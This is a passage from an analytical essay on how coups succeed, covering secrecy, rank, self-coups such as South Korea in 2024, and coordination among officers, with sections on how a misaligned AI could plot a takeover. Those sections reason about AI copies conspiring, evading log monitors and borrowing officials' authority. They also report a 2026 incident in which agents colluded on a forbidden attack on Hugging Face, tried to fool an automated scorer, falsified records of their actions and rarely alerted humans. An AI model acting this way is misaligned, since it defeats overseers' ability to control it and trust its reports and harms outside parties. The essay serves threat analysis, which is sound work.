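The number n includes everyone the plotters have approached, even those who refused. If half the officers approached refuse, finding ten willing ones means telling twenty, and the chance of staying secret falls from 82% to 67%. Refusals are probably more dangerous than in the model, since an officer who has turned down a coup has a strong reason to report it before somebody else does and names him.

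How long a plot lasts matters as much as how many people know about it. Suppose the 2% is the risk per person per week. Seven people who must keep a secret for three weeks, roughly the position in Ghana in 1966, accumulate 21 person-weeks of risk and have a 65% chance of keeping it. Over a year, their chance would fall to about 1 in 1,600. Plotters can therefore gain a lot by recruiting late. If four officers know for three weeks and bring in thirty more only on the last day, the plot stays secret 72% of the time. If all 34 know for the whole three weeks, it stays secret 13% of the time.

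The weakest part of the model is its assumption that lapses are independent. A colonel starts with the friends he trusts most, so the tenth recruit is probably riskier than the first, and the chance of keeping the plot secret would then fall faster than 0.98ⁿ. Lapses also come in clusters, because an arrested plotter may give the police the other names. This makes little difference to whether the plot survives, since a single leak already ends it in this model, but it can lead to the arrest of plotters who might otherwise have escaped.

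Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a more elaborate model of the same kind to examine whether people could have kept quiet about a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure. The model predicted that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon fail, even on generous assumptions about how well people keep secrets.

Critics attacked the mathematics almost immediately. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the reader mjrobbins argued that the equations were flawed, that without them only an ordinary probability curve remained, and that nothing supported the values Grimes had put into it. The economist Richard Tol added that survival models with changing risks had existed since 1972. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agreed that bigger and longer conspiracies are more likely to be exposed, but argued that a basic error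 distorted the whole model.

The same criticism about values applies to the 2% above. Nobody has measured how often coup plotters talk, so only the direction of the effect is reliable, not the numbers. Grimes's threshold is also of little use for coups, because far fewer people need to know about them, often for only a few weeks. The 3,000 soldiers of 1966 were well over his limit, but few of them were conspirators in his sense.

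Evidence on how real plots come to light is poor, and I know of no good systematic count. The account of a plot usually comes from the government that broke it up, which has informers to protect and may have invented the plot. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has a separate code for attempts that the ruler may have staged, which applies when the ruler is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of inventing the attempt. The Ghanaian cases suggest that a plot can also go unrecognized even when many people have seen it. In 1967 the police knew that the troops were moving but were mistaken about the reason.

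### Copies of an AI as plotters

AI companies run many copies of the same model at once, each working on its own task. If a misaligned AI needed a planning staff, it could use other copies of itself instead of recruiting people who might reveal the plot.

Human plotters have to sound people out, and every approach risks exposing the plot. Copies of an AI might be able to predict fairly well how other copies would respond, because they all came from the same training. They also have no brothers in the presidential guard and no families that the police can threaten. And there could be no humans who know the plan, in which case none could inform on it.

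Copies of a model do not automatically share an aim, though. They have different instructions and have seen different things, and a model that pursues a hidden goal in one situation may not pursue it in another. Whether the copies would cooperate is partly an empirical question.

If copies of an AI model shared the same traits, their lapses would no longer be independent, and a large conspiracy would be much easier to keep secret. If 100 plotters each have an independent 2% chance of revealing the plan, it stays secret 13% of the time. If the 2% is instead the chance that the model has a trait that makes every copy report the plan, then either all 100 report it or none does, and it stays secret 98% of the time.

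The same similarity works against the AI once something goes wrong. A test that exposes one copy probably works on the others, whereas the police must find human plotters one by one. Developers can also store what each agent wrote and did, and often its reasoning. If somebody who samples these logs has even a 0.1% chance of noticing something wrong in any one agent's log, the chance that 700 agents all escape notice is about 50%. Using copies therefore replaces the risk of betrayal with the risk that someone discovers the plot in the logs, which depends on how hard the developers look.

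### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far on how copies of an AI behave as accomplices comes from July 2026, when several hundred AI agents at OpenAI cooperated on something their developers had forbidden. OpenAI has published its own report and let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. The researchers' findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

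OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had launched tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages for others in a software store they all used.

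Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began soon joined it. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, and some agents in turn assigned tasks of their own. Newcomers often understood terse messages that seem to lack the necessary context, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to the agents being the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some ruined their own attempts in order to get information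 for the others, occasionally after other agents had pressured them.

Defection was rare. Agents often noted in their recorded reasoning that their instructions did not allow the attack, but this seldom changed what they did. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting humans, but none that did. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and some saw no way to do it.

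If these agents had chosen independently, the absence of reports in 1,300 transcripts would put the rate of informing below roughly 0.25% per agent, well under the 2% in the model above. But they did not choose independently, and copies that never report in one setting might always report in another, such as one with an obvious person to tell. Developers could easily test whether they do.

The agents did share one problem with human conspirators, which was knowing whom to trust. Anyone who could write to the board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. These signatures could prove only that the same agent wrote two messages, not that the agent was on their side, and a developer who joined the board could have signed messages too. At least one agent acted on a signed message without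 checking the signature.

### How people found out

The agents hid their activity poorly, but people still took weeks to understand what they were doing. The chronology comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the software store, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

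On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. After finding that the agents had taken control of it, OpenAI cleaned up the store and restarted its tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. The report concedes that OpenAI's incident response leaders had not realized that the earlier board existed or understood why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

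Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. A separate alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned that its own agents were responsible nine days after the main attack began and 23 days after the first alarm in June.

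This resembles the drive from Ho to Accra more than a well-kept secret. People saw the activity, but it may have looked less alarming than it was because it was part of an authorised test. The agents wrote their plans on an open board and left their reasoning in the logs, so this doesn't show that AI agents are good at hiding. They did try to evade automated checks, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records of their own actions, but every case the investigators found was a small test. The investigators found only weak and rare signs of an attempt to deceive people.

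The agents' aim was also far from taking power. Most of them were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and the check they were worried about did not exist. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products. An AI that planned to seize a state would have to hide from people deliberately, and for more than five days. The incident provides almost no evidence on whether current models could do this.

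The incident does show that logs give less protection than they seem to. Most of the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to give much of the reading to other AI agents. These were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The investigators found no sign that these copies had lied to them, but said they could not rule it out. If the same model is both plotting and reading the logs, the correlation that keeps copies loyal to one another could also make the reader loyal to the plotter. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last.

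On this evidence, a capable AI could probably fill the role of the inner circle alone, with copies of itself doing the planning that Kotoka and Afrifa did. It could keep the plan secret for as long as its developers failed to read or understand its records, which in 2026 was a matter of weeks. It would still need rebel troops. Seven hundred agents could write the orders for a march from Tamale, but the soldiers would have to believe that the orders came from someone entitled to give them.

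## Rank, office and starting from inside the state

Rank is the usual proof that someone is entitled to give orders. In coup attempts since 1950, generals have succeeded nearly twice as often as lower-ranking officers, and sitting leaders who tried to extend their own rule illegally have succeeded even more often.

### Who leads coups

Most lists of coups record what happened to the ruler in more detail than who moved against him. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, sorted 474 attempts between 1950 and 2020 by whether civilians or soldiers led them and, for soldiers, by rank. They counted as leaders only people who visibly acted against the government on the day, for instance by announcing its fall on the radio or leading troops to a ministry, so the dataset omits generals who encouraged a captain in private but stayed at home.

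The leaders of 452 coup attempts could be identified. The full results are in Eschenauer-Engler's dissertation, *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (2023), which includes the joint article.

| Who led | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officers (mostly generals and admirals) | 46% | 58–69% (estimate) |
| Middle-ranking officers (mostly majors to colonels) | 33% | About 36%, together with junior officers |
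| Junior officers (captains and below) | 14% | See above |
| Civilians | 8% | About half |

The senior officers' success rate is an estimate from the other figures. About half of all attempts succeeded. Middle-ranking and junior officers account for roughly 76 of those successes and civilians for about 17, so senior officers must have succeeded in 58% to 69% of their attempts, depending on how the 22 attempts without a known leader turned out.

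Chile in 1973 shows the difference rank makes. In June a lieutenant colonel, Roberto Souper, sent tanks against the presidential palace, and the army's commander-in-chief, General Carlos Prats, put the revolt down the same day. In September the heads of the armed services, including Prats's successor, Augusto Pinochet, acted together and overthrew the government. When the army's commander leads the coup, the government loses the person who would have organised its defence.

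But an officer's title can be a poor guide to his influence. Colonels or lieutenant colonels led six coups in Mauritania between 1978 and 2005, and for many years colonel was the highest rank an active Mauritanian soldier could hold. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre therefore class these leaders as senior. Other armies promote so freely that a general may have little influence.

For this reason Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, sorted 477 military coups by the leaders' political position. They classed insiders, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, as "elite officers", and everyone else, whatever his rank, as a "combat officer". Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt appears in both categories. In 1952 he was a colonel outside the political elite when he helped to overthrow the king. In 1954 he was still a colonel, but he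 was a member of the junta when he pushed aside its head, General Naguib.

Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. That 47-point gap is wider than the gap of 22 to 33 points between senior officers and the rest in Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's data. The two lists differ in other ways too. For example, Albrecht and colleagues require the plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven. Still, the comparison suggests that an office inside the government helps plotters more than rank alone.

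The political scientist Naunihal Singh reached a similar conclusion about rank in *Seizing Power* (2014), which covers 1950 to 2000. According to Orbach's summary in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders. Singh did not assign a rank group to a quarter of his 471 cases, partly because some coups had leaders from several levels.

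Because plotters choose when to act, these figures don't measure how much a promotion would improve a particular plotter's chances. Generals may succeed more often because they start with good odds, or because they have more to lose and so wait for better odds.

Firepower explains little of the pattern. Majors and colonels control fighting units most directly, but their coups succeed much less often than those led by generals, who mostly command through these officers. This gives some support to Capozza's argument that a plotter's influence comes from command and closeness to the centre of power as well as from arms.

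### Coups led by civilians

Only 35 attempts had no active soldier among their leaders, and about half of those attempts succeeded. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Retired generals count as civilians here, so some of these leaders probably still had friends in the military.

The clearest success is Qatar in 1995, when Crown Prince Hamad bin Khalifa al-Thani took power from his father, the emir. He held no active military post under this classification, but he was the heir, so officials who obeyed him had expected to serve him eventually anyway. Senegal's prime minister also held office in 1962, but his attempt failed because the army would not support him.

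Coup records can also leave out soldiers. The Marshalls' list names President Joseph Kasavubu as the only leader of the 1960 coup in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which makes the coup look civilian. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre object that this omits Colonel Joseph Mobutu, the chief of staff, who played a crucial part. A civilian can lead a coup without commanding troops, but someone who does command them usually has to help or at least stand aside.

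### What rank supplies

An officer's rank makes his orders look lawful. A soldier can be punished for refusing a superior's order but normally not for obeying a routine one, so he has little reason to ask what it is for. This is how Colonel Kotoka's brigade could send 600 men south from Tamale without explaining why. Units deciding whether to join are also more likely to believe that the coup has already won if a senior officer announces it.

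Japan's coup attempt of February 1936 shows what happens without that authority. Lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers, assassinated several political leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. According to Orbach, they became almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer. They had spent their careers obeying such men and hoped some of them would take over the rebellion. When those allies withdrew, it had nobody to lead it.

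High office also gives a plotter access to the people he needs to detain. In May 2014, Thailand's army commander, General Prayut Chan-o-cha, declared martial law and invited the rival political leaders to talks at an army club in Bangkok. He detained them there when he announced the coup, and needed no tanks to do it. The politicians would not have come to a meeting called by a captain.

Senior officers also know the government's defences, often because they designed them. An army commander knows which battalion guards the capital, who leads it and which other force the ruler keeps in reserve. A lieutenant has to find these things out and may alert someone in the process. President Allende appointed Pinochet to command the Chilean army nineteen days before the coup, which put Pinochet in charge of the troops Allende would need to resist one.

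These advantages fail when a higher authority speaks against the plotters. In 1936 Emperor Hirohito said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if his generals did not act, after which even sympathetic officers could not support the rebels. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators included senior officers, but both sides believed that soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. The plot collapsed once the radio announced that he had survived.

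In August 1991, the Soviet high command supported an attempt to remove Gorbachev, as Beth Rabinowitz notes in *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book in The Strategy Bridge. The coup's leaders had the rank to order their troops to storm the Russian parliament, but they cancelled the attack because they came to believe the troops would not obey.

### Self-coups

A president or prime minister starts from a higher position than any general. Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, in which such a leader illegally seizes or extends power, and researchers who do count them disagree about which acts qualify. Singh includes General Acheampong's 1975 purge of middle-ranking officers in Ghana, which Acheampong already ruled. Rabinowitz thinks this is a mistake, because nearly all autocrats purge their armies and counting purges as coups would make the category useless.

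Qi uses a narrower test, counting a case as a self-coup only if the leader extended his time in office beyond its original limit by extra-constitutional means. President Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and ruled by decree in 1992, but Qi counts his case only because the 1993 constitution then let him run again. Qi discarded 229 of the 279 "incumbent takeovers" in an earlier dataset because the leaders had gained power without trying to stay longer.

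A version of Qi's list that ends in 2023 has 83 attempts, of which 64 (77%) succeeded, close to the 79% given earlier for a longer list. The methods used in these attempts fall into four groups.

| What the leader did | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the rules on terms or re-election, or became leader for life | 64 | 51 |
| Delayed or cancelled elections | 8 | 8 |
| Moved to a new post or ruled through a figurehead | 7 | 5 |
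| Refused to accept an election result, or rigged one | 4 | 0 |

Most of these leaders worked through parliaments, courts and referendums, often over months. Their officials could keep doing their ordinary jobs, and few had to do anything openly criminal. The three leaders who refused to accept defeat needed officials to break the law quickly and in public, and all three failed. The high overall success rate therefore comes mostly from slow, legalistic extensions and is a poor guide to what happens when a sitting leader attempts a sudden seizure.

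### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol made such an attempt on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. A decree then banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Martial law lasted about six hours.

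Qi's definition might exclude this case, because Yoon did not openly extend his term, which ran until 2027. But the case fits the broader meaning of a self-coup. The Constitutional Court later found the declaration unlawful and removed him from office.

On paper, Yoon had almost everything that coup plotters usually lack. He was the lawful commander-in-chief, his defence minister supported him, and the constitution allowed presidents to declare martial law in an emergency. But it also required him to end martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members voted to end it, so he had to keep 151 members from casting that vote.

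| Whose cooperation he needed | What they did |
|---|---|
| Defence minister and a few senior commanders | Sent troops to the Assembly |
| Police | Blocked the gates, but too late and too loosely to keep members out |
| Air-control staff in Seoul | Held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would explain their purpose |
| Special forces | Broke into the main building, but did not force their way into the chamber |
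| Commanders in the field | Did not carry out instructions to drag members out |
| A deputy head of the intelligence service | Did not help to arrest politicians, by his own account |
| Assembly members | Climbed fences if necessary, and voted |

At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and Yoon gave way before dawn.

The order to move was easy to obey because it came through the normal chain of command and soldiers had no way of knowing whether a threat to the Assembly was real. The instruction to remove elected politicians was much harder to mistake for a routine duty. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the door and bring out the people inside. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar instruction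 from his superior and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag members out, but the Constitutional Court believed the officers.

Secrecy delayed the helicopters. Few people knew the plan, and the air-control staff did not, so they treated the flight like any other unexplained request to enter restricted airspace. The delay lasted more than half an hour, and the vote came only two and a half hours after the declaration.

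Yoon's case shows that even a leader who lawfully holds office can get troops to a building and still fail to get them to do what he wants inside it. Soldiers may not always refuse at this point. Yoon might have prevented the vote if the flights had been earlier, or if he had sent two hundred men who thought the Assembly was full of traitors.

The fall of President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines in 2001 also shows that a president's authority depends on people who can withdraw their obedience, though it involved no martial-law decree. The army's commanders did not need to seize anything. They had said they would no longer follow Estrada's orders, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*.

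### What authority governments have given to AI

An AI has no rank, and soldiers have no duty to obey it. It may still have access to government systems, or permission to make certain decisions on an official's behalf.

The United States has moved quickly to give its armed forces these tools. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses for their models. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. Much of this is office work, such as drafting and summarising, but planning tools come closer to command. Thunderforge, a project that began in 2025, aimed to put AI agents into operational planning, first in the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 called for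 agents that would support decisions from campaign planning to strikes.

Rules on human approval are firmest where the consequences are most obvious. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. An American directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but not that a person approve every shot. Civilian agencies must provide human oversight when they use AI for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, though those rules exempt national security systems.

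Limits on AI are looser in planning work. An officer may have to sign an order, but an AI may already have chosen which reports he read and which three options he saw. Governments publish far more about the software they buy than about how often officers change its proposals, so it is hard to tell how much authority these systems have in practice. I know of no government that has openly given an AI general command over troops.

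### Whether an AI with access is more like a president or a lieutenant

One could argue that a misaligned AI inside a defence ministry would resemble Yoon more than Lieutenant Arthur, who drove to Accra with 120 men in 1967. Arthur had to get into the system from outside, whereas an AI that already scheduled transport, sorted intelligence and drafted orders would begin at the centre, with staff used to acting on its work. It might not need to win anybody over, only to let staff carry on as usual. On this view, its prospects are closer to those of sitting leaders who attempt coups, about three-quarters of whom succeed.

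Officials can take back authority they delegate to an AI, and doing so is usually easier than removing a president. South Korea's Assembly ended martial law within hours, but removing President Yoon took an impeachment vote and then a court ruling four months after his decree. The official who gave an AI access to a database can usually cancel that access the same day, without proving that the AI did anything wrong.

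Another reason the success rate of sitting leaders does not apply to an AI is that people obey a president because he is the president, whereas they act on an AI's draft because they think a minister or general has approved it. If they learn that he has not, the draft has no authority. A forged approval might get round this, but it would have to hold up if someone phoned him to check.

Ruling through a figurehead may be a closer parallel, since it separates real power from formal office. Qi found three leaders who tried it, and all three succeeded. One was Vladimir Putin, who became Russia's prime minister in 2008 while Dmitry Medvedev took the presidency. An AI that decided what a minister saw and signed might have some of the same influence. But Putin still held high office, and many powerful officials owed him their careers, so they would have had reasons to side with him if Medvedev had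 tried to dismiss him. An AI whose access had been cancelled would have no such supporters unless it had won them beforehand.

However, officials can cancel an AI's access only if they notice a problem and can manage without the system. OpenAI took 23 days from its first alarm to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of its models, but he allowed the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The AI was not resisting, and the department could plan for the change. If an AI were misusing its access, six months would be far too long, and an emergency shutdown might leave the ministry without logistics or communications just when it needed them.

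So the protection from withdrawing the AI's access depends on how long that takes compared with how quickly the AI could do something that withdrawal would not undo. A ministry that could return to its old procedures within an hour would be much better protected than one that had dismissed the staff who knew them.

Replacing those staff would also remove some of the people who might obstruct a plotter. The air-control officers in Seoul delayed a self-coup by asking what a flight was for. If the same AI had requested and approved the flight, nobody would have asked. A separate system that rejected every flight without a stated purpose might be an even better obstacle than a tired officer, as long as the AI making the request could not change its rules.

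Rank supplies knowledge of plans and defences, which an AI could probably get from its system access alone. It also supplies the ability to give orders that look lawful, which an AI could get only by borrowing the authority of an officeholder, who might notice. Rank therefore falls under the middle verdict. Like Yoon's authority, borrowed authority would be weakest when soldiers received an order they could not mistake for routine. Yoon held a lawful office and already had special forces inside the building, but his commanders still did not clear the chamber.

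## Why other military units join, resist or wait

Once a coup begins, commanders of uninvolved units often have to choose within hours, and with little reliable news, between two groups that both claim the right to give them orders. The evidence suggests that many put backing the winner ahead of their own politics. A coup can therefore gain support because officers expect it to succeed, and it can collapse because they expect it to fail even when the plotters have more guns.

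### Battle, election or coordination game

Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup is more like a coordination game than a battle or an election. In a coordination game, each person wants to do what the others are doing. In the older view of coups as battles, the stronger and more skilful side wins. Orbach associates this view with Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. In the older view of coups as elections, each officer backs the side he agrees with and the more popular cause wins.

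His formal version uses a game called the battle of the sexes. A couple disagree about where to spend the evening, but each would rather accept the other's choice than go out alone. Two colonels in a coup are in a similar position. Each favours one side, but both would rather end up on the same side than order their men to shoot at each other.

Singh drew on his worldwide list of coup attempts and about 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in ten attempts in Ghana. His book closely follows seven Ghanaian attempts and the Soviet attempt of 1991. His definition of a coup attempt requires some part of the military, police or security forces to act, so it excludes the purely civilian attempts that Powell and Thyne include. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes the definition in full.

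The battle account has trouble explaining why coups involve so little fighting. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause or start a firefight with fellow soldiers, according to the review in The Strategy Bridge. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he said that strong plotters win quickly and almost silently, and that heavy violence is a sign of weak plotters using force to compensate. But a battle between very unequal sides would also end quickly, so low casualties don't rule out the battle account. Cases in which the better-armed side lost are stronger evidence against it.

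Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose, which is evidence against the election account. They cited their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he describes officers who preferred one side but backed the other because it was starting to win and they feared a civil war. He points out that the Spanish Civil War began with a coup that neither side could settle.

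Officers also have reasons to remember their choices this way. They can more easily tell a researcher or a court martial that the plotters seemed to be winning than that they wanted the plotters to win. Singh found motives hard to establish even after interviews of about six hours. Some participants convincingly explained their coup as a response to an elected leader's undemocratic behaviour, but he later learned that they had started plotting years before that behaviour.

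His statistical case against the election account has weakened too. In a blog post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he wrote that democracies were no more or less likely than other regimes to experience coup attempts. By 2022 he said that countries between full democracy and full autocracy were the most vulnerable. Qi's figures also show far more frequent attempts under military governments than under democracies. This suggests that a government's legitimacy may affect whether anyone tries to overthrow it, though it is little evidence of which attempts succeed.

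Orbach objects that ideology mattered in Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936, neither of which is in Singh's sample. In both cases, though, it seems to have worked partly by shaping what officers expected others to do. A German officer who despised Hitler still had to wonder whether his soldiers would follow him while Hitler lived, and he knew that other officers were wondering the same thing.

The statistical support for Singh's account rests on just two patterns, as Sutton (2016) pointed out in a review of *Seizing Power*. Coups succeed more often when higher-ranking officers lead them and in countries where earlier coups succeeded. Singh thinks generals succeed more often than captains because their claims to be in control are more believable, but Sutton replies that generals may simply have more troops. Majors and colonels control fighting units most directly, yet their coups have a poor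 record. This counts against Sutton's explanation but doesn't prove Singh's.

Ghana's failed coup of April 1967 is also a difficult case for Singh's argument. He argues that the rebels nearly won because their broadcast confused senior officers and discouraged them from resisting. But by his own account, the attempt failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz, the reviewer in The Strategy Bridge, takes this as evidence that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

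The coordination account probably best explains the behavior of undecided officers who can expect to keep their careers whichever side wins. It explains less about strongly committed officers, and only a few of those are needed to start or stop a coup. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases also come from one country, where officers had seen many coups and knew how they usually went.

### The officer's choice

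A simple calculation shows why an undecided officer might ignore his politics. Suppose he commands a battalion and thinks the coup has a chance p of winning. If he joins, he gains a when it wins, perhaps a promotion, and loses b when it fails, which could mean prison or execution. If he stays loyal, he gains c when the coup fails and loses d when it wins. On average, joining is worth pa − (1 − p)b and loyalty is worth (1 − p)c − pd. Joining is better when

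p > (b + c) / (a + b + c + d).

With a = 2, b = 10, c = 1 and d = 4, the threshold is 11/17, or about 65%. These values are invented, but they reflect that the winners can usually harm an officer who chose wrongly more than they can reward one who chose well. The penalty for loyalty lowers the threshold considerably. If c and d were both zero, the officer would need an 83% chance of victory before joining.

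In practice, the commander can also wait. He can keep his men in barracks, say the telephone line is bad, and pick a side once the result is clear. Suppose both sides would resent this a little, so waiting lowers his payoff by 1 whoever wins.

| Chance that the coup wins | Value of joining | Value of staying loyal | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | −4 | −1.5 | −1 |
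| 65% | −2.2 | −2.25 | −1 |
| 80% | −0.4 | −3 | −1 |
| 95% | 1.4 | −3.75 | −1 |

Waiting is an officer's best choice when the coup's chance of success is between 40% and 75%, so an officer who puts it at 50% will stay in his barracks.

One visible defection can then change his mind. Suppose he believes that a neighbouring regiment would openly change sides by midday in 70% of successful coups but only 20% of failed ones. If the regiment does change sides, his estimate of the coup's chance of success rises from 50% to 78% and he joins. If it hasn't done so by midday, his estimate falls to 27% and he helps the government.

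A unit's decision to join a side changes other officers' estimates of which side will win only if it surprises them. If a regiment's commander is the chief plotter's brother-in-law, everybody expected him to join, so his decision hardly affects anyone's estimate. An officer also learns less from later defections than from the earliest ones, because he knows that some commanders are only copying others, though each new battalion still adds guns to the side it joins.

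### What a public signal does

Officers have to guess how strong the plotters are and what other officers are guessing. Economists often study this problem with a model called a global game. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) adapt one to coups so that researchers can estimate it from coup records.

In their model, a government's strength θ is the share of possible participants who must join for a coup to succeed. A government with a θ of zero or less falls whatever anyone does, and one with a θ above 1 survives even if everybody joins. In between, if all the officers knew θ exactly, either everyone or no one might join, because each would do what they expected the others to do.

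The model removes this ambiguity by giving each officer a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. An officer then joins only if his estimate is below a cut-off. As the errors shrink towards zero, the coup wins whenever θ is at most B/(1 + B), where B is what an officer gains by joining a winning coup divided by what he loses by joining a failed one.

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 10, a coup could defeat only governments that a sixth of the possible participants could bring down. The formula also works if the gain and loss are measured against staying loyal, which makes them 6 and 11. The share then rises to 35%, which is 100% minus the officer's threshold of 65%. Punishing loyalists therefore roughly doubles the strength of the governments that a coup could defeat.

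The model simplifies a lot. When the errors are tiny, it predicts that either everyone joins or nobody does, which rarely happens in a real army. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave the theory only limited support. The model also counts all participants equally, whereas Capozza argues that adding more people achieves nothing by itself.

Officers can coordinate more easily around an event that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. Casper and Tyson (2014) argue in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* that street protests give plotters this common knowledge. A large protest shows how unpopular a leader is, and because it is public, each member of the elite knows that the rest have seen it too. In their model, the elite therefore react more strongly to a protest than the information in it justifies.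 They also find that protests have a larger effect on coups in countries with free media, which is consistent with the model. But free media may accompany other things that make coups easier, so this finding supports their argument without proving it.

Madagascar's coup of October 2025 looks like an example. After about two weeks of protests over water and power cuts, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit, refused to act against the crowds and joined them. Within days, President Andry Rajoelina left the country and the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power.

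The case doesn't settle which account is right. The soldiers may have agreed with the protesters, as the election account suggests, or they may have concluded that the president would lose power. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so other officers had good reason to take its change of sides seriously.

### Why a country's past affects the odds

*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others join as well. When a government survives an attempt, they all learn that it is fairly strong and know that the others have learned this too. They may then not attempt another coup, however dissatisfied they become, because nobody expects the others to join. Singh reasons similarly that an officer who saw the last coup succeed will expect others to support the next one. Rabinowitz doubts that the past has this much influence, because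 a respected new leader could blame earlier failures on incompetent leadership.

The number of defections an officer needs to see could depend heavily on his initial estimate of the coup's chance of success. In a country where coups often succeed, he might start at 50% and need one surprising defection to pass 75%. In a country that has never had a coup, he might start at 1%. He would then need to see five defections to pass 75%, assuming each was as strong evidence as the one above and none of the commanders was copying another.

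This is probably one reason coups are rare in long-established democracies, alongside their wealth and better policing. Anderson makes a related objection to applying game theory everywhere. He thinks countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from a country like Chile in 1973.

### Fear of the plotters

The penalty for staying loyal, d, depends on how the plotters treat the people who opposed them. In the officer's calculation, raising d from 4 to 20 lowers his threshold from 65% to 33%. So a reputation for brutality could help plotters win.

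Purges could also stop officers from waiting. Capozza argues that officers who might have waited commit themselves early because the winners of a coup purge the losers. Suppose the officer loses 3 instead of 1 if he waits and the coup wins, because the new government treats those who waited almost as harshly as loyalists. Waiting is then never his best choice. He stays loyal if he thinks the coup's chance of success is below 65%, and joins if he thinks it is higher.

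Capozza finds that this works only up to a point, because purges also harm those who carry them out by destroying much of what made the state worth seizing. If people expect a junta to be brutal enough, it is no longer worth joining. At the extreme, nobody attempts a coup because the state has become worthless.

The threshold formula assumes that an officer who joins the winning side is safe, but a savage junta may also purge its own supporters. If an officer expects the winners to treat him just as badly whether he joined or stayed loyal, then a equals −d, the threshold rises to 100%, and no evidence of the plotters' strength will persuade him to join. His incentive to join depends on how much better he expects the winners to treat their supporters than everyone else.

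The same reasoning applies to governments. Capozza concludes that terror protects a regime when it is selective and topples it when it is indiscriminate. An officer gets little from being loyal if his president purges loyal and disloyal commanders alike. If c, his reward for loyalty, were −8 instead of 1, his threshold for joining a coup would fall from 65% to 25%.
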